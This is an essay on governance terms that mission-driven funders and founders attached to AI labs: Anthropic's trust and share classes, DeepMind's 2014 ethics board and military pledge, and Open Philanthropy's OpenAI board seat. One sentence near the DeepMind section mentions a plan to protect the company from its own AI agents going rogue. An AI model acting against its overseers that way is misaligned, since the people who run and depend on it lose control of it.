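# Non-monetary terms in the funding of safety-minded AI labs: what they were and what they achieved

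## What funders of an AI lab can ask for besides a return

Building the most capable AI systems costs so much that all the labs doing it, whether companies or charities, depend on outside money. Most of it comes from venture funds, technology companies and public shareholders, who invest for a return or a strategic gain. A smaller amount, which mattered most in the labs' early years, is mission-driven money, granted or invested by funders who mainly want to influence how safely labs develop AI. A share of the profits is of limited use to funders who fear that the technology could cause a catastrophe, so they want some control over the lab's conduct. Since 2014, several labs have accepted terms meant to provide it.

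Three labs account for most of the history of these terms. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014. OpenAI started as a charity in 2015 and later capped its investors' returns. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave outside trustees the power to elect a majority of its board, and kept that arrangement when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. How strong most of these terms are depends on the rules about who appoints a board and who can take it to court.

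### Directors and shareholders

Shareholders supply a company's capital and have a claim on its profits, but they do not run it. Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under *Directors and Officers* in the Delaware Code, a board of directors manages the business or oversees the people who do. The board hires and fires the chief executive and sets long-term strategy, normally by majority vote. The company's charter, its founding document, can change many of these default rules.

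Open Casebook's *The Basic Corporate Law Problem & Solutions* describes two basic checks on directors, shareholder votes and shareholder lawsuits. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally choose the board and remove it, with or without a reason. Lawsuits enforce the directors' "fiduciary" duties. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, explains that directors owe the company and its stockholders loyalty, which forbids them from serving themselves, and care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors with no conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

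Directors owe these duties to stockholders only as investors in that one corporation. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 Delaware case, a shareholder argued that directors should consider stockholders' whole portfolios because prudent investors diversify. The court kept to the traditional single-company view. A pension fund with shares in many companies might lose heavily if an AI lab's product wrecked other businesses, but the lab's directors would owe it nothing for those losses.

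### Charities, companies and public benefit corporations

A charity has no shareholders. Its directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose, often choose their own successors, and answer mainly to a state attorney general. Directors of an ordinary company should instead do what they think is best for stockholders, within the law. When a charity's board has the final say over a for-profit company, this is called nonprofit control.

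Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) on 1 August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020). A PBC is a for-profit company and can pay dividends like any other, but under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

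Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) gives a lab's board only a little more freedom to put safety ahead of profit. The board of an ordinary company could already hold back a dangerous product and defend the delay as good for stockholders in the long run, and the business judgment rule would very likely protect it. A PBC's board can hold the product back even while admitting that stockholders will lose by it. But the statute doesn't say how much weight stockholders' interests should get, so a board that always favored them would be hard to catch.

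Members of the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation (PBC) for neglecting its public benefit, because its directors owe them no duty on account of that benefit. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and the Delaware Code requires them to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. For Anthropic, 2% would be $30 billion of stock at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion given in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Anthropic's listing lowered the requirement to $2 million of stock, which a safety-minded donor could afford and which buys about 24,100 shares at the $83 offer price reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026).

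A lawsuit over the balancing duty would be hard to win, because a director meets the duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Damages are also unlikely. A charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, and unless it provides otherwise, an unconflicted director's failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report or have an outsider check it.

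Anthropic did not think the PBC form was sufficient. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. A funder who wants directors to be held to the public interest has to negotiate for that or find founders willing to provide it.

### Four kinds of term

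The most far-reaching term a funder can ask for is power over directors. This is a control right, meaning a legal power over a company's decisions rather than a share of its profits. A veto over a sale is another example. Power over directors has the advantage of covering decisions nobody foresaw when the parties signed. It can also be used indirectly. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can elect and remove the directors who have that power.

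A limit on returns works by changing investors' incentives. OpenAI used a profit cap, which limited what an investor could receive and sent everything above that to the nonprofit. Investors who have reached the cap gain nothing from a reckless product launch, but the cap doesn't restrain those far below it, and every investor always has a reason to want it removed.

Funders can also ask for more exact promises about conduct, such as never selling to armies or stopping the training of a model that fails a safety test. Outsiders can often check whether the lab kept such a promise, but whether anyone can enforce it depends on where the promise is written. The other party to a contract can sue over a breach, while a lab that breaks a pledge on its website risks mainly embarrassment. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status is also a promise about conduct, written into the lab's charter, which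 a few shareholders may enforce.

Funders can also ask for rights to information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft Anthropic's terms as its outside lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions and may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. These rights don't by themselves let trustees block anything, but without them trustees would have little basis for choosing directors.

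### How a $10 share can control a board

A company's charter can let someone with almost no money in the company choose most of its directors. In an invented example, a lab called Lantern has 1,000 ordinary shares. The founders own 400, and venture investors paid $600 million for the other 600. Lantern's charter also creates one special share, which a trust buys for $10. That share pays no dividend and earns nothing if Lantern is sold, but it lets the trust elect three of the five directors. The ordinary shareholders elect the other two.

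If the trust's three directors want to postpone a product and the other two do not, the three can outvote them and postpone it. The investors cannot remove the three without cause, because under the Delaware Code, only the class of stock that elects particular directors can do that.

The Supreme Court of Delaware upheld the main device, stock that carries votes but no property rights, in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). Two families held equal voting power in a grocery company, Giant Food, and each elected two directors. To prevent deadlock, they created a single $10 share that paid no dividends and elected a fifth director, and issued it to the company's lawyer. The court reasoned that Delaware law allows such stock, and that it did not matter legally that there was only one share or that its price was nominal. Companies have also let one class of stock elect most of the board, as in *Insituform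 of North America v. Chandler*, where one class elected two-thirds of the directors.

At Giant Food, the lawyer had no deadlock to break for fourteen years. Then, in 1964, he sided with one family, the board made him president by three votes to two, and he voted his own share to help approve a fifteen-year employment contract for himself. The court did not rule on whether that was proper. A holder who starts with no financial interest may later acquire one, which is presumably why Anthropic's trustees hold no equity and take no share of profits.

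An override lets other parties change or remove a protective term without its guardian's consent, so it can take away the trust's power. Suppose Lantern's charter allows holders of 75% of the ordinary shares to cancel the special share by vote. At first the investors have 60% and need help from the founders. Two years later Lantern sells 1,000 new shares to new investors. The founders' 400 shares are now 20% of the total, and the investors hold the other 80%, so they can cancel the special share whenever they agree to. Ordinary fundraising has given them this ability without anyone amending the trust's powers. The trust's directors can foresee this, and may grow cautious long before any vote.

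Lantern could have guarded against this by raising the threshold over time, as Anthropic did with its own override, or by selling the newcomers non-voting shares and leaving those out of the count. Non-voting shares carry a financial stake but no vote for directors. Lantern could also have had no override. A charter amendment needs the board's recommendation as well as stockholder approval, as a law-review article also called *The Delaware Way* explains, so the trust's three directors could decline to recommend one. The case for an override is that trustees can go wrong too, and Morley and colleagues call Anthropic's a failsafe that protects stockholders against them.

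### Who asked for the term

Mission-driven funders can take credit only for terms they bargained for, not for terms the founders had already settled on. The table shows who proposed the main terms. It includes Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk.

| Lab | Term | Kind | When | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Ethics board | Promise about conduct | 2014 | Its founders, when selling to Google |
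| OpenAI | Nonprofit control | Power over directors | Charity from 2015, for-profit arm from 2019 | Its founders, some of them also donors |
| OpenAI | Board seat for Open Philanthropy | Power over directors | 2017 | Part of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant |
| OpenAI | Profit cap | Limit on returns | 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's leaders |
| Anthropic | PBC status | Promise about conduct | 2021 | Its founders |
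| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Power over directors, with information rights | First version 2021, Trust 2023 | Its founders |
| Anthropic | Class F share | Power over directors | 2026 | Anthropic, for its co-founders |

Only Open Philanthropy's board seat was part of a bargain with a mission-driven funder. At DeepMind, the founders made the demands and a commercial buyer accepted them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to classify. Its first version appeared in the documents for the company's 2021 funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to AI safety research. Morley and colleagues trace the idea to the founders' convictions, so it counts as a term the founders offered. But founders who expect safety-minded investors may well include terms those investors would have asked for.

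Founders who volunteer to be constrained say they do so out of conviction. Anthropic argues that the public bears much of the risk from AI but has no contract with the company, and so cannot charge for that risk as a customer or supplier would. Such terms may also help a lab recruit researchers who would hesitate to join an ordinary company, or earn it a reputation for responsibility with customers and governments.

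The fourth reason is protection from investors. It deserves some suspicion, since power that shareholders lose often ends up with the founders, so it helps to check whom each term binds. Anthropic's Trust can replace most of the board that employs the founders, so on paper the founders gave up some power. The Class F share binds only other people. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds this single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. A founder could sincerely want both terms, and the legal text is not enough to determine the motive.

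### Three tests of a term

A lab needed mission-driven money to adopt a term only if commercial investors would have refused it. Commercial investors often ask for board seats themselves. The venture investors in *Klaassen v. Allegro*, a dispute over control of a Delaware company, had the right to elect three of its seven directors. A board majority elected by people with no stake in the profits is a more unusual request. Investors may also accept a term but pay less for the shares, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested some might do because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to Zinner, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. That rules out a general refusal in 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2021, when the company had no comparable business.

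The best test of a term is whether it is enforced when that would deny investors a large gain or remove a founder from his job. A trust electing directors whom everybody already wanted is little evidence that the term would hold in a dispute. A term can fail this test without being breached, if whoever is meant to enforce it backs down or the other parties use an override.

A non-monetary term may have changed a lab's decisions about safety, or it may mainly have drawn staff and money. It changed a decision if, for example, the lab delayed a release or turned down a contract that it would otherwise have taken. This is difficult to establish from outside, because a board that fears its trustees may drop a risky plan before anyone writes it down. The effect on recruitment is easier to see, but it depends on what people believe about the term, so a term can attract staff even if nobody ever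 uses the power it grants.

A single term can both attract staff and change a lab's decisions, and the first effect can contribute to the second. Suppose a researcher joins Lantern because she believes its trust would block a reckless launch. Three years later the trust's directors block one, partly because of her test results. If the directors had approved the launch, the same term would have brought a skilled employee to a project she had hoped it would restrain.

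## The conditions DeepMind's founders set when they sold to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. In January 2014 they sold it to Google for about $600 million. They did not have to sell. According to Hodson's 2019 investigation *DeepMind and Google*, which drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources, the company had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* noted that Facebook apparently wanted DeepMind too. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google and could ask for more than money.

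### What Google agreed to

News of the sale and of an ethics board came out together in Efrati's (2014) report for the technology site The Information, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. According to a sentence from the report quoted in the forum thread *has someone had a polite word with them*, DeepMind had pushed for the board, which would devise rules for how Google could and could not use the technology. Commenters in the thread already disagreed about what this meant. One guessed that the board would deal with privacy and everyday product safety and have little to do with catastrophe. Popular Science also reported that the board was a condition of the deal, but said it had no idea what the board would do.

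The board was established by a contract that the press did not report for five years. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the acquisition, and that senior London barristers had drafted it. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, and stopped Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. If that is accurate, the founders had obtained something close to a control right. But the right applied to a technology that did not yet exist, and somebody would have to decide when it did. Hodson does not report that the board had any power over the products DeepMind would build in the meantime.

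The other condition was a limit on military use. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) reports that Hassabis secured a pledge from Google never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. The pledge could have been a contract clause or only a spoken assurance.

### Jaan Tallinn's seat and stake

If any investor asked for these terms, the most likely is Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work and so a weak source for his motives, quotes him as investing in AI companies to "have a voice of concern from the inside." SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a conference biography, lists him as a former "investor director" of DeepMind, the usual title for someone who represents investors on a start-up's board.

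Tallinn commented on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended with about 1% of the company. That stake was too small to block a sale or dictate its terms. Reports of the conditions credit them to DeepMind or to Hassabis, and none mentions a demand from Tallinn. He may well have argued for them as a board member, but a seat that comes with an investment normally ends when the investor sells, and Google bought the whole company. By 2023 Tallinn regarded his AI investments as a failure, judging by the headline of Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*.

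Peter Thiel, the largest early backer, had the opposite worry. Hodson recalls a 2009 talk in which Thiel said his biggest fear was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised, and the sale earned him and other early investors a return of 5,000%.

As far as the public record shows, the founders bargained alone, and mission-driven money did not pay for the ethics board or the military limit. These conditions may have lowered the price Google paid DeepMind's shareholders, but there is no public evidence that they did.

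### The ethics board

Google was slow to set up the board. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* still described it as a work in progress. The Guardian asked both companies several times who sat on the board and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well", and that its discussions were confidential because it was an internal body. Neither company named the members. One of Hodson's sources, close to both companies, said that all three founders were members.

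One meeting became public because it went badly. *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind in which Elon Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended a gathering at Musk's company SpaceX. The reviewer identifies it as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. According to Mallaby, the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard. The passage comes from a chapter on the founding of OpenAI, which both men backed, and Hassabis was angry about it. OpenAI opened in December 2015, and a month later Hassabis told the Guardian that the safety board was progressing very well.

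Neither Musk nor Hoffman worked for Google, so their involvement is hard to reconcile with an "internal" board. DeepMind may have had two bodies, a legal panel that included the founders and a looser group of advisers, or a single body that shrank after the SpaceX meeting.

The outside half probably lapsed because DeepMind gained rivals. Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best AI developers into a single team, an idea people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. A board that controls one lab's AGI protects the world only if no other lab is about to build AGI. Once OpenAI existed, that was no longer a safe assumption. Outsiders who knew enough to advise DeepMind were also likely to have ties to its rivals, so DeepMind had little reason to show them its plans again.

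A second DeepMind panel, about which much more is known, had similar trouble. Suleyman set up a health division in 2016. Because its work needed patients' records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British medicine and technology to oversee it. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was window-dressing, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it by saying that members had no duty of confidentiality and could criticise the company openly. This was a real power that DeepMind's AGI board lacked.

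Despite this openness, the panel had no say over ownership. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google absorbed the health division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, but Google had still shown that it could take over part of DeepMind when it wanted to.

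### The bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders evidently thought the 2014 contract was not enough, because they spent years trying to replace it with a different legal structure. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in May 2021. According to the summary in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), the leaders' proposals included a partial spin-out and a move to a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

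Under the proposed partial spin-out, DeepMind would have become a separate company in which Alphabet, Google's parent since 2015, kept some of the shares. Alphabet could still have profited, and its control would have depended on how many votes its shares carried and how many directors it could appoint. Under the nonprofit proposal, Alphabet would have given up both control and profits, unless it kept some of the profits by contract, for instance through a licence to use DeepMind's technology.

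Alphabet seems to have had little reason to agree to either. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, Hodson reports, and spent £200 million on staff. It billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for work that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone to cover those losses and supply its computers, most obviously Alphabet. The founders would have been asking Alphabet to keep funding the lab while giving up its say in how the lab was run.

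The founders had some leverage. Many researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have had them at DeepMind than at Facebook. The founders were also approaching the date when they could leave with the rest of their money from the sale. But a source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed this date back by two years. Hassabis, whose own shares had probably been worth around £100 million, also wanted above all to build AGI, so a threat to leave and lose access to Google's computers would not have been very convincing.

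Alphabet called the talks off in late April 2021, and DeepMind told its staff. Another ethics board would still review DeepMind's work, but according to Singh, Google would staff it mostly with its own executives, who might have to oppose their employer's commercial interests. By contrast, all three founders had seats on the board that Hodson described in 2019, and the contract protected DeepMind against Google.

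### The limit on military use

The military pledge lasted longer in public than the ethics board, partly because Google adopted a similar policy of its own. The company's published AI principles ruled out weapons from 2018 until 2025, when Google removed that exclusion. In April 2025, TIME wrote that the promise to Hassabis "is no more" and that Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to militaries.

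A harder test came in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use of their models. Turner (2026), then a safety researcher at DeepMind, describes what followed in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He wrote a 25-page counter-proposal that included oversight mechanisms and contract language against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner never heard that they used it. About 250 employees signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Senior managers assured Turner that Google would not sign a contract allowing any lawful use.

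Google signed the agreement in April. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that it allowed "all lawful use" and surprised the company's own AI researchers. Turner, who resigned over it, considers its restrictions weaker than those in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. He is a campaigner and not a neutral witness, but even without his account, a contract for all lawful use conflicts with a promise of no military use.

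Since then, resistance has come from people who had no part in the 2014 agreement. According to Fortune headlines, DeepMind's British staff voted in May 2026 to unionise over military contracts, and in June the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a push for oversight of how governments use Google's AI.

### Why the conditions did not hold

The Review Agreement was a weak contract because Google made its promise to a company it was about to control. Google owned all of DeepMind from 2014, and the sole owner of a British company can ordinarily replace its directors by a simple vote. If Google broke the promise, DeepMind would have been the natural party to sue, but its directors would have had to take to court a shareholder that could dismiss them.

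The founders could have avoided this problem by making an outside charity a party to the agreement, with its own right to sue, or by keeping a special share, like the trust's share in the Lantern example, that let someone other than Google elect directors. Hodson's account mentions neither. The contract protected the technology but left Google with the ordinary powers of ownership, including control of the budget and top appointments and the right to reorganise.

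The founders and their staff could instead threaten to leave. Turner judged that Google would disregard the loss of a hundred ordinary research engineers but might listen to ten it could not easily replace, and he did not find ten such people. In his Transformer essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, he asks when employees' influence would ever produce a binding provision if it could not produce one in this case. Dean left Google some weeks after the essay appeared, although Turner knows of no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.

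Secrecy spared Google even the risk of embarrassment. Outsiders did not know what the Review Agreement contained until 2019, and they never learned who sat on the board. For example, if Google had ignored the board in 2017, nobody outside could have noticed. The military limit was simpler, and journalists could see when Google abandoned it. By then, Google was evidently willing to accept the embarrassment.

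### The case for Google's ownership

On a more favourable reading, the founders got what they mainly wanted even though they lost most of their legal protections. Google supplied computing power that few other companies could have, and covered losses that would have forced an independent laboratory to close or to sell products early. Hodson, who was sceptical about much else, wrote in 2019 that Google had so far not interfered much. Under Google's ownership, DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

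Safety work also continued at DeepMind. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* reports that an internal body, the Institutional Review Committee, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold. It lists as a failure an external advisory council that Google set up for itself, which met significant resistance. Whether people listen to such a body may matter more than how eminent its members are. DeepMind also has a safety framework for its most capable models, and Fortune reported that in June 2026 the company unveiled a plan to protect itself from its own AI agents if they went rogue.

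This is a fair defence of Google as an owner, but a weaker defence of the terms. Google had its own reasons to pay for research and avoid accidents, and it might have done both if Hassabis had asked for nothing in 2014. The conditions were meant for cases in which Google's interests conflicted with the founders' concerns. Military contracts were one such case, and Google took them. AGI would be the other. If the Review Agreement is still in force, the board's power over AGI has not yet been tested, and Google would have a strong interest in disputing that AGI had arrived.

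## Open Philanthropy's seat on the OpenAI board

Three years after the DeepMind sale, a philanthropic funder did gain a role in governing a leading AI lab. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a fifteen-month-old charity and had no investors who might have objected to a donor on the board.

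### The terms of the grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. According to Open Philanthropy's account (2017), which OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication, Open Philanthropy responded by proposing to give $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI would not have to spend on safety. Karnofsky would join the board and, jointly with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

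Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if AI powerful enough to transform society arrived within twenty years, a few labs at the research frontier would have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that only worked on reducing risks. It identified two such labs, OpenAI and DeepMind, and a possible third, a smaller company called Vicarious. A funder close to one of them could make safety research more respectable, get to know leading researchers, and be ready to respond to unforeseen events. DeepMind already belonged to Google, so OpenAI was the obvious choice for a donor.

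When OpenAI launched, it promised to distribute AI broadly, but Open Philanthropy thought that labs might have to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected some in future. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

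Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy's view that OpenAI was one of the two leading labs rested largely on the opinions of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked there. It consulted safety organisations and other AI labs before deciding, but a funder that relies on a lab's own employees for advice is badly placed to find out that the lab is a poor choice.

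Open Philanthropy's control right was modest. It described one seat and a shared oversight role, and mentioned no veto, no right to choose a later director, and no power to withhold an instalment if OpenAI ignored Karnofsky.

### How much of OpenAI's money it was

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was equal to 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding donors had pledged, but those donors had delivered much less. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that OpenAI had raised $130 million by 2019. If that total includes the whole grant, Open Philanthropy supplied about 23% of it.

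OpenAI's nonprofit reported $51 million in expenses for 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). A yearly instalment of $10 million would have covered about a fifth of that, and the whole grant about seven months of spending at the 2018 rate. Open Philanthropy still gave less than Elon Musk, who had been giving $5 million a quarter, according to OpenAI's lawyer in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

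### Whether the money bought the seat

In his blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Ben Hoffman (2017) disputed the view, held by some people at the time, that Open Philanthropy had got the seat cheaply. He reasoned that the grant, equal to 3% of the pledges to OpenAI, could hardly matter to OpenAI, which must therefore have wanted something else in return for the seat. He thought the obvious candidate was endorsement, because Open Philanthropy's material support signalled to everyone who trusted its judgement that OpenAI was a serious safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

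Hoffman worried more about newcomers a year later than about people who already followed the subject. Someone deciding where to donate or work would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as a recommendation. If the other safety organisations Open Philanthropy funded did not criticise OpenAI openly, the newcomer would take their silence as consensus.

Hoffman's readers challenged both steps of the argument. One pointed out that OpenAI might not yet have the money it had been pledged, so $30 million could be a large share of what it had to spend. Another asked whether OpenAI needed anybody's endorsement, since it had famous founders and was hiring all the talent it wanted. Hoffman replied to the first that if the grant was small for OpenAI, it served as an endorsement, and if it was large, Open Philanthropy was helping to enlarge an organisation that, in his view,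 made AI more dangerous.

The figures that came out later support Hoffman's critic on the money. A donor who supplies a fifth of the budget is paying for more than a ritual. The other half of Hoffman's dilemma is a weaker objection than it looks, because a funder could reasonably accept speeding OpenAI up slightly in return for making it much more careful. Whether Open Philanthropy got that trade depends on what Karnofsky achieved on the board, which we can't judge from the size of the grant.

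Hoffman was partly right about endorsement. One of Open Philanthropy's own stated reasons was that leading labs could raise the profile and legitimacy of work on AI risk. The field therefore gained some of a frontier lab's prestige, while the lab gained the approval of one of the field's large funders.

Dustin Moskovitz later gave an insider's account in forum comments. He described the attitude of Sam Altman, who then co-chaired OpenAI's board with Musk, as closer to "hey would you like to join in on this?", with no hard feelings if the answer was no. In his view, Altman wasn't offering a seat to close a deal he badly needed. Moskovitz had sat on the board of Vicarious and considered it normal for a young organisation to give seats to its major backers. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit arm somewhat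 before 2019, or its first donors might have given more.

Moskovitz is an interested party, since critics were accusing him of having paid to speed up a dangerous race. He doubted that the grant had accelerated OpenAI, and said OpenAI should have been able to draw on up to $1 billion from its original funders. He was too optimistic about those pledges. Musk's giving, which PBS puts at a total of about $38 million, ended in May 2017, two months after the grant. Altman may not have felt he needed Open Philanthropy's money in March, but OpenAI had good use for it by the summer.

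Open Philanthropy's account and Moskovitz's are compatible. OpenAI asked for safety funding, Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership, and Altman welcomed it. Open Philanthropy would probably not have given $30 million without a role in governance, but OpenAI may have conceded little by granting the seat. In 2017 one of Hoffman's readers suggested, as pure speculation, that OpenAI would have given Karnofsky the seat for nothing, and charged for it only to have an excuse for refusing others. The grant shows that a mission-driven funder could obtain a modest control right from a charity whose leaders already shared most of the funder's concerns. It is poor evidence that such a funder can extract one from a reluctant lab.

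### What Karnofsky achieved

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant every year and ask, among other things, whether the partnership had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities. Karnofsky and Moskovitz have given general answers in public. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time", and that taking part in early decisions had been important and beneficial. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare for it, but he thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

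According to Moskovitz, Karnofsky made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged the rest of the leadership to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure how much he could legally share, and added that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes. In these remarks, neither man names a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky.

This vagueness is only weak evidence that he achieved little. Directors normally keep board discussions confidential, so one who had achieved a great deal might be just as vague. And if a chief executive drops a plan because he expects a director to object, the plan does not appear in the minutes.

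Even complete minutes would not show what difference Karnofsky made, because others at OpenAI wanted the same things. The first item on his list was alignment research. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that now controls the company, Christiano led that research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed foundational work on training models with human feedback. He and Amodei were already at OpenAI when Karnofsky arrived, and would presumably have pressed for the same research under any board. Karnofsky may have helped them get staff and computers, or they may have needed no help.

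The most revealing evidence of what the seat achieved would be Karnofsky's role in OpenAI's 2019 decision to create a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. He was a director at the time. The charity's board governed the new partnership, as Chan Loui explained to 80,000 Hours, so the seat Open Philanthropy had obtained at a research charity now carried a vote over a business with outside investors. The seat affected a great deal of money and power if Karnofsky insisted on the charity's control or on a lower cap, but very little if he merely approved what Altman proposed. His public remarks are too general to tell which he did.

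Karnofsky held a large share of the board's formal vote only briefly. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017, briefly one of about four after Musk left in February 2018, and one of eight by the end of 2020. With eight directors, he needed four allies to win a vote. He had to rely mostly on persuasion, and his weekly visits may have been more useful for that than his vote.

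### His departure and Helen Toner's arrival

Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI's researchers made the partnership easy to start, but also ended his part in it. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report, based on three people familiar with the attempt, that researchers, including the scientist who later formed Anthropic, asked the board to push Altman out and left after they failed.

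If the report is right, the board faced the kind of dispute for which a safety-minded funder would want a seat, but Open Philanthropy's director had close family on one side. Altman's allies could have attributed any support Karnofsky gave the researchers to family loyalty. If he had opposed them or stood aside, the funder would have lost its say in the most important personnel question OpenAI had yet faced. A director without those ties could have judged the complaint on its merits and expected the others to listen.

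According to Loeber, Karnofsky resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because of his wife's role at Anthropic. Loeber could not find an exact date, but OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from its website between October and November. So for some months OpenAI's board had included the husband of a co-founder of Anthropic, a rival lab. Karnofsky joined Anthropic himself in January 2025 to work on its safety policy, Fortune (2025) reported.

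Helen Toner joined the board before Karnofsky left. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September, describing her as director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with expertise in AI policy. The announcement mentioned that she had once worked at Open Philanthropy but did not present her as its representative. Wikipedia's article *Helen Toner* states that Karnofsky invited her to replace him, and that Open Philanthropy had funded the Georgetown centre's creation with a grant of $55 million over five years. She therefore had strong links to the funder, even if she owed it no formal duty.

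Sources disagree about whether Open Philanthropy had a right to choose Toner. Loeber thought that Karnofsky's seat "appeared to be permanent" and inferred that he had picked his successor. A reader replied beneath the essay that the arrangement had covered only three years and had long since expired, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not imposed her. Neither Loeber nor the reader produced a contract to support their account.

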